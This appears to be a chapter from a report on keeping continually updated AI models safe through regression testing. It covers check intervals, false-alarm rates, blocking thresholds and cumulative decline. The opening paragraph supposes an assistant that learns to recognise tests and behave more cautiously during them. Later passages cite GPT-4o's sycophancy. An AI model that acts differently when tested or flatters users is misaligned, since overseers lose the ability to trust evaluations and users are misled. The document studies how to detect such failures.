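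The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It might learn how to exploit security flaws from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also refuse less often, because most people who object to a refusal are honest and are pleased when the assistant gives in. Or it might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Constant testing might not help, since the assistant could also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

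A developer could avoid that last problem by saving a copy of the weights, testing the copy and then deleting it, so that the assistant in use never encounters the test. This method also weakens the claim that there is no fixed object to test, because the copy does not change. The remaining difficulty is speed. If the weights change every hour and a thorough test takes three days, the result applies to a version 72 updates old.

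The Initiative proposes several remedies, but acknowledges that none is fully developed:

| Remedy | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drift bounds | A new evaluation starts automatically when the model has moved too far from the tested version | A small change in the weights can have large effects on behaviour |
| Update logs | The developer records what the model learned from its users | Logs help to explain a failure but do not prevent it |
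| Separate components | Safety behaviour stays in a part of the model that does not learn | Current models have no such separation |
| Continuous certification | Regulators monitor the model's behaviour in real time | They would need constant access and would still have to choose what to measure |
| Checks of internal mechanisms | Software verifies after each batch of updates that the parts responsible for refusal still work | Existing methods assume a model that does not change |

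Drift bounds are probably the closest to practical use if the developer measures drift in behaviour rather than in the weights. Richter and colleagues' betting test already does this, but only for behaviours that someone has thought to test.

The FDA's plans suggest another approach, approving the method of updating instead of each new version. Its guidance covers devices that update themselves and devices that adapt to a single hospital or patient, and suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. But in all six of its worked examples, the manufacturer makes the change itself and tests it before release. To show that an automatic method was reliable, a manufacturer would first have to test many of the versions the method produced.

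In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that the leading models did not yet use continual learning at scale. Cursor's coding model comes close, because the company keeps retraining it on users' reactions. Cursor tests each version before releasing it, so it briefly has a fixed model to test. But with a new version every five hours, about 14 newer versions would have appeared by the time a three-day confirmatory test finished.

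Cursor's method keeps most of the benefit of learning from users and delays each improvement by only a few hours. The method would be much harder to use if every customer's copy learned separately, because a developer with 10,000 customers would have 10,000 different models to test.

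## How often to test and how many false alarms to accept

Every check costs money and can raise a false alarm, but a long gap between checks leaves users with a faulty model for longer. Maintenance engineers face the same trade-off with machines, and their methods show how to balance the two. Few AI developers have published the estimates needed to apply these methods, so the costs and rates in the AI examples are invented.

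### A model of the best interval

Suppose that regressions arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ a week, and that each one does an amount of harm $h$ for every week it goes undetected. The developer runs a check every $T$ weeks, each check costs $c$, and a check always finds a regression that is present. A regression is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so it lasts $T/2$ weeks on average before the next check finds it. The total cost is then

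$$\text{cost per week} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rhT}{2}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{rh}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}}$$

If a check costs $1,000, a regression arrives every ten weeks on average, and each does $20,000 of harm a week, the best interval between checks is one week. The developer then spends $1,000 a week on checks and can expect another $1,000 a week of harm from regressions it has not yet found.

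The interval does not need to be exact. Checking twice or half as often would raise the total cost from $2,000 to $2,500 a week. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the harm, a developer that underestimates the harm by a factor of four will choose an interval only twice as long as it should be.

*Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) studies a similar model, in which a machine breaks down at random and stays broken until someone inspects it. In one example, the machine earns $1,000 a day, fails after 100 days on average, and costs $100 to inspect. The square-root formula gives an interval of 4.6 days, close to the exact answer of 4.7. If an inspection costs $90,000, the formula gives 138 days, but the exact answer is 468. The formula is reliable only when the interval is much shorter than the average time between failures.

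The formula should count harm to all users, but the people who pay for the checks may bear little of it. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five language models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tests that miss regressions or raise false alarms

If a test has sensitivity $s$, a regression goes through $1/s$ checks on average before one of them finds it. The first check comes after half an interval on average, and each further check adds a whole interval, so the regression lasts $T(1/s - 1/2)$ weeks. False alarms make each check more expensive. If a check raises one with probability $a$, and investigating it costs $f$, the best interval becomes

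$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c + af}{rh\,(1/s - 1/2)}}$$

In the example, a sensitivity of 50% shortens the best interval from a week to about four days. With perfect sensitivity but a 5% chance of a false alarm that costs $20,000, each check effectively costs $2,000, and the best interval lengthens to about ten days. With both faults, the best interval is a little under six days. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) derives nearly the same formula for factories with long production runs.

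The formula assumes that each check has the same chance of catching a regression, even one that earlier checks missed. That is reasonable if the test missed it by chance, but not if the test contains no question about it. Suppose the test always catches half of all regressions and never catches the other half. Its sensitivity is still 50%, but extra checks now help with only half the regressions, so the best interval is about ten days instead of four. Running OpenAI's launch tests on GPT-4o more often in April 2025 would not have revealed the flattery, because none of them measured it.

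Cervical screening shows how a better test can justify a longer interval. *Extension of cervical screening intervals with primary human papillomavirus testing* (Rebolj, Cuschieri and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1.3 million women followed after English laboratories compared the older smear test, which looks for abnormal cells, with a more sensitive test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. Among women under 50 whose first result was negative, the next round of screening found severe precancerous changes or cancer in 1.21 per 1,000 after an HPV test and 4.52 per 1,000 after a smear. The researchers concluded that the interval for women aged 25 to 49 could safely increase from three years to five. England set out the change in its *Extended Screening Interval Clinical Pathway protocol* (2025).

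Testing more often than necessary brings little benefit. *Screening for Cervical Cancer*, a review of guidelines, cites a large American study which estimated that yearly smears would gain 69,248 years of life and three-yearly smears 69,213. Yearly testing produced many more false positives and follow-up examinations. But very long gaps are risky. In another study, women screened every 3.5 to 5.5 years had about twice the cancer incidence of women screened more often.

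### When the dates of updates are known

In the model, a regression can begin at any time, but a developer knows when it will release an update. Suppose the developer in the example updates its AI model every four weeks and all its regressions come from those updates. A perfect $1,000 test before each release would cost $250 a week on average and prevent all the harm. The weekly schedule costs $2,000 a week in checks and harm, and three of every four checks examine an AI model that has not changed since the previous check.

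Some regressions arise without a known update, for example because of a faulty server. If these make up a tenth of the total, the formula gives an interval of about three weeks between scheduled checks for them. An outside customer whose provider announces nothing still needs the original model.

Running a full test on every update is too expensive when updates are very frequent. A company that produces a new version every five hours would spend about $34,000 a week on $1,000 tests, so it would have to rely mainly on cheaper tests.

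Two other assumptions can fail. The first is that harm accumulates at a steady rate. In a staged rollout, it starts small and grows as more users receive the update. The second is that a regression ends as soon as a check finds it. If the developer takes two weeks to agree on a rollback, testing daily instead of weekly prevents only about three days of harm, and a faster decision would prevent more.

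### When to block an update

A flag does not always justify holding back an update. Let $p$ be the probability that the flagged regression is real, $H$ the harm it would do after release, and $D$ the cost of the delay. Users and the developer bear the cost of the delay whether or not the flag is correct. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater:

$$p \times H > D \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{D}{H}$$

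The threshold depends on how serious the regression would be. In these examples, a week's delay to an ordinary update costs $30,000:

| Possible regression | Harm if real | Cost of a week's delay | Block if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises contracts slightly less well | $40,000 | $30,000 | 75% |
| The model gives dangerous help that it used to refuse | $10 million | $30,000 | 0.3% |
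| The same safety failure, in an update that repairs another safety fault | $10 million | $530,000 | 5.3% |

For the severe safety failure, the developer should block a flagged update while it investigates, even if the flag is almost certainly wrong. Suppose only one update in 1,000 has such a failure, and the test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A flag then raises the probability of failure from 0.1% to about 0.45%. More than 99% of flags would be false, but 0.45% is still above the threshold of 0.3%.

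The third case differs because the old version is already doing harm. If its fault causes $500,000 of harm a week, a week's delay costs $530,000 instead of the usual $30,000. The same 0.45% is now well below the threshold, so the developer should release the update and watch it closely. Where possible, it is better to separate the repair from the other changes and release it first. The developer might also block the old fault with a temporary filter while testing the update.

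The threshold depends only on the ratio between harm and delay, so a developer doesn't have to put a dollar value on severe harm, which is difficult. It might decide, for example, that the failure would be 300 times as bad as a week's delay. A more serious problem is that the developer has an incentive to underestimate the harm, because users bear most of it while the developer bears much of the burden of delay. Fixing the ratio before seeing any test results makes it harder to underestimate the harm. The FDA's change plans for medical software similarly fix the pass marks in advance.

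Current practice is less systematic. Chishti set thresholds by intuition in a trial of release tests, and lists how to calibrate them as an unsolved problem.

### Many tests at once

A developer that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm on most harmless updates:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, so that each one flags only results that chance would produce 0.25% of the time. This brings the overall false alarm rate back to about 5%, but a test that had an 80% chance of catching a particular regression now has only about a 40% chance. Another is to run fewer tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a small set based on the product's most important uses and on past failures.

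A developer can also combine the results before making a decision. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, start from a paired comparison of two versions, counting only the answers that change between right and wrong. The researchers, who work at Amazon, combine several benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the changed answers from all the benchmarks. It works best when a decline affects many abilities.
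- The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a decline and calculates how often chance would produce evidence that strong in at least one benchmark. It works best when a single ability gets worse.
- Fisher's method combines the significance levels of the separate benchmarks and is a compromise between the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a significant result at the 5% level. At most 15% of harmless updates will then raise a false alarm, however many benchmarks the developer uses.

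To check for false alarms, Kübler and colleagues ran the same small Llama model again and then served it with different software, on different chips, and on one chip instead of eight. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong, but their method flagged none of these harmless variations. It did flag a larger Llama model that lost only 0.29 percentage points of accuracy after a memory-saving change. The standard error was 0.14 points, so the method would sometimes miss a real decline of 0.29 points.

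The pooled test can miss a decline that the max drop test and Fisher's method detect. One compressed version of the small model scored only 0.11 points lower overall, and the pooled test found nothing unusual, but the other two tests each gave a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. With so many versions compared, this could still be a false alarm.

Kübler and colleagues also shortened a test by asking a model about 12,000 questions ten times each, with some randomness in its answers, and removing those it always got right or always got wrong. The new test was just over half as long but kept 86% to 89% of the changed answers in two later comparisons. Halving the cost of a check would shorten the best interval in the earlier example from seven days to five. The developer should still keep some questions that the model always answers correctly, because a sudden failure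 on those would reveal a serious fault.

### Two-stage testing

A confirmatory test can make flags much more reliable. Suppose that 5% of 2,000 updates contain a regression. The first test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the confirmatory test has 90% and 95%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Updates | Real regressions | Harmless updates | Share with a real regression |
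|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Flagged by the first test | 470 | 90 | 380 | 19% |
| Flagged by both tests | 100 | 81 | 19 | 81% |

The developer runs the slower test on 470 of the 2,000 updates. Running it on all of them would catch 90 regressions instead of 81, but raise 95 false alarms instead of 19. A customer can first run an even cheaper check, such as log-probability tracking, to find out when the model has changed at all.

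A confirmatory test can change whether the developer should block an update. In the earlier example of a small loss of skill, a week's delay was justified only if the flag had at least a 75% chance of being right. A first flag is right 19% of the time and a confirmed flag 81% of the time, so only the confirmed flag justifies the delay. For the rare safety failure, a negative result on the confirmatory test lowers the probability of a real failure from 0.45% to about 0.05%, and the developer can release the update. A second positive result raises it to about 7.5%. The flag is still probably a false alarm, but 7.5% is far above the 0.3% threshold and would justify blocking even the update that repairs another safety fault.

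These figures are too optimistic if the two tests share a weakness. Suppose half of the 380 false alarms come from an automatic grader that marks the new version down for its formatting, and the confirmatory test uses the same grader. The second test would confirm all 190 of those and about 10 of the others, so only 29% of confirmed flags would be real.

Test failures in ordinary software often share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 810 flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. A confirmatory test for a model should therefore use new questions and a different grader, and preferably separate servers.

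### What happens when most alarms are false

People stop acting on alarms that are usually wrong. Google's experience with flaky software tests is an example. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. An average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so about 15 would fail even if the code was sound. When a test that had been passing began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Micco wrote that engineers quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests, though he gave no count.

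More recent data show how much time unreliable tests can waste. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied automatic checks of code changes in 1,960 open-source projects. Developers repeated 52,610 of these checks, and in 68% of those cases at least one part both passed and failed on the same code. The total wait for final results was 339 years, and the median was two hours, compared with two minutes for checks that nobody repeated. Developers mostly repeat checks whose results they already doubt, so the 68% is not the false alarm rate for all failures.

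Ignoring unreliable, or "flaky", tests can be worse than investigating them. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, applied programs that predict which tests are flaky to 10,000 consecutive test runs of Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. When the programs called a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time. But if Chromium's engineers had dismissed every failure that the programs labelled flaky, they would have missed about 76% of the real faults that their tests had caught. Real faults were so rare among the failures that even a small share of wrong predictions was enough to miss most of them. Flaky tests also revealed more than a third of the real faults.

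Chromium's system repeats a failed test up to five times and blocks the change only if every attempt fails. At the time of Micco's report, Google used a similar rule that required three failures in a row. Such rules suit ordinary software because the same code should normally give the same result. They would be dangerous for a language model because many of its real faults are intermittent. If an update makes an agent delete the wrong file in 10% of runs, the chance of six failures in a row is one in a million, so the developer would dismiss a serious fault as noise. The developer should instead run the test many times on the old and new versions and compare how often each fails.

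Ignored alarms reduce a test's sensitivity in practice. If staff investigate only half the flags from a test with 90% sensitivity, they will find only 45% of regressions. With the two-stage system, they would find 81% if they investigated every confirmed flag. This is a problem for the blocking rule, which can require a developer to act on safety flags that are false more than 99% of the time. The developer can have software hold the flagged update, run the confirmatory test, and alert staff only if that test is also positive. With ten updates a week, staff would get about one alert every two weeks instead of more than two a week.

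### Small declines that add up

A developer may reasonably accept a small loss on one test in return for other improvements. But if it allows each update to score up to one point below the previous version, 12 updates in a year could lower a model's score from 80% to 68% without any of them failing.

Medical researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no more than a set margin worse than the standard one. A slightly worse treatment can pass and become the standard for the next trial. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how repeating this can gradually make treatments less effective, an effect called bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

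According to the same paper, if 10% of patients in a trial switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A routing error that sends some users in an A/B test to the wrong version creates the same problem, because it makes the difference between the versions look smaller than it is.

A 12-point loss is the worst case. Some updates will raise the score, and chance gains and losses will partly cancel out. Changes will not cancel out if every update pushes the model in the same direction, as can happen when a developer keeps rewarding users' approval. Setting a margin does not by itself prevent decline. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials.

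The remedy is to compare every update with a fixed baseline as well as with the version before it. For new migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo. Suppose a developer allows a loss of one point from the previous version and three points from the baseline, and each update loses 0.9 points:

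| Update | Loss from the previous version | Loss from the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Passes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Passes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | Fails the baseline comparison |

The fixed baseline also makes the decline easier to measure. Detecting a loss of 3.6 points takes about a sixteenth as many questions as detecting one of 0.9.

The baseline must be good. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing a new treatment is as good as another means little without strong evidence that the other one works. OpenAI's late-March version of GPT-4o was already sycophantic, so if OpenAI had used it as a baseline for flattery, a later version that flattered just as much would have passed. For behaviours like flattery, the developer also needs an absolute limit.

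The developer has to keep the old version runnable, since stored answers cannot show how it would handle new questions. As models improve, the old baseline becomes too easy to match. If a model's score rises from 70% to 85% over a year, a later version could lose nearly all of that gain and still match a baseline of 70%. The developer should then adopt a newer baseline, but only after a full assessment and only if the new version is clearly better on the behaviour in question. Replacing the baseline on a fixed date, whatever the results, would build any decline since the last replacement into the new standard.
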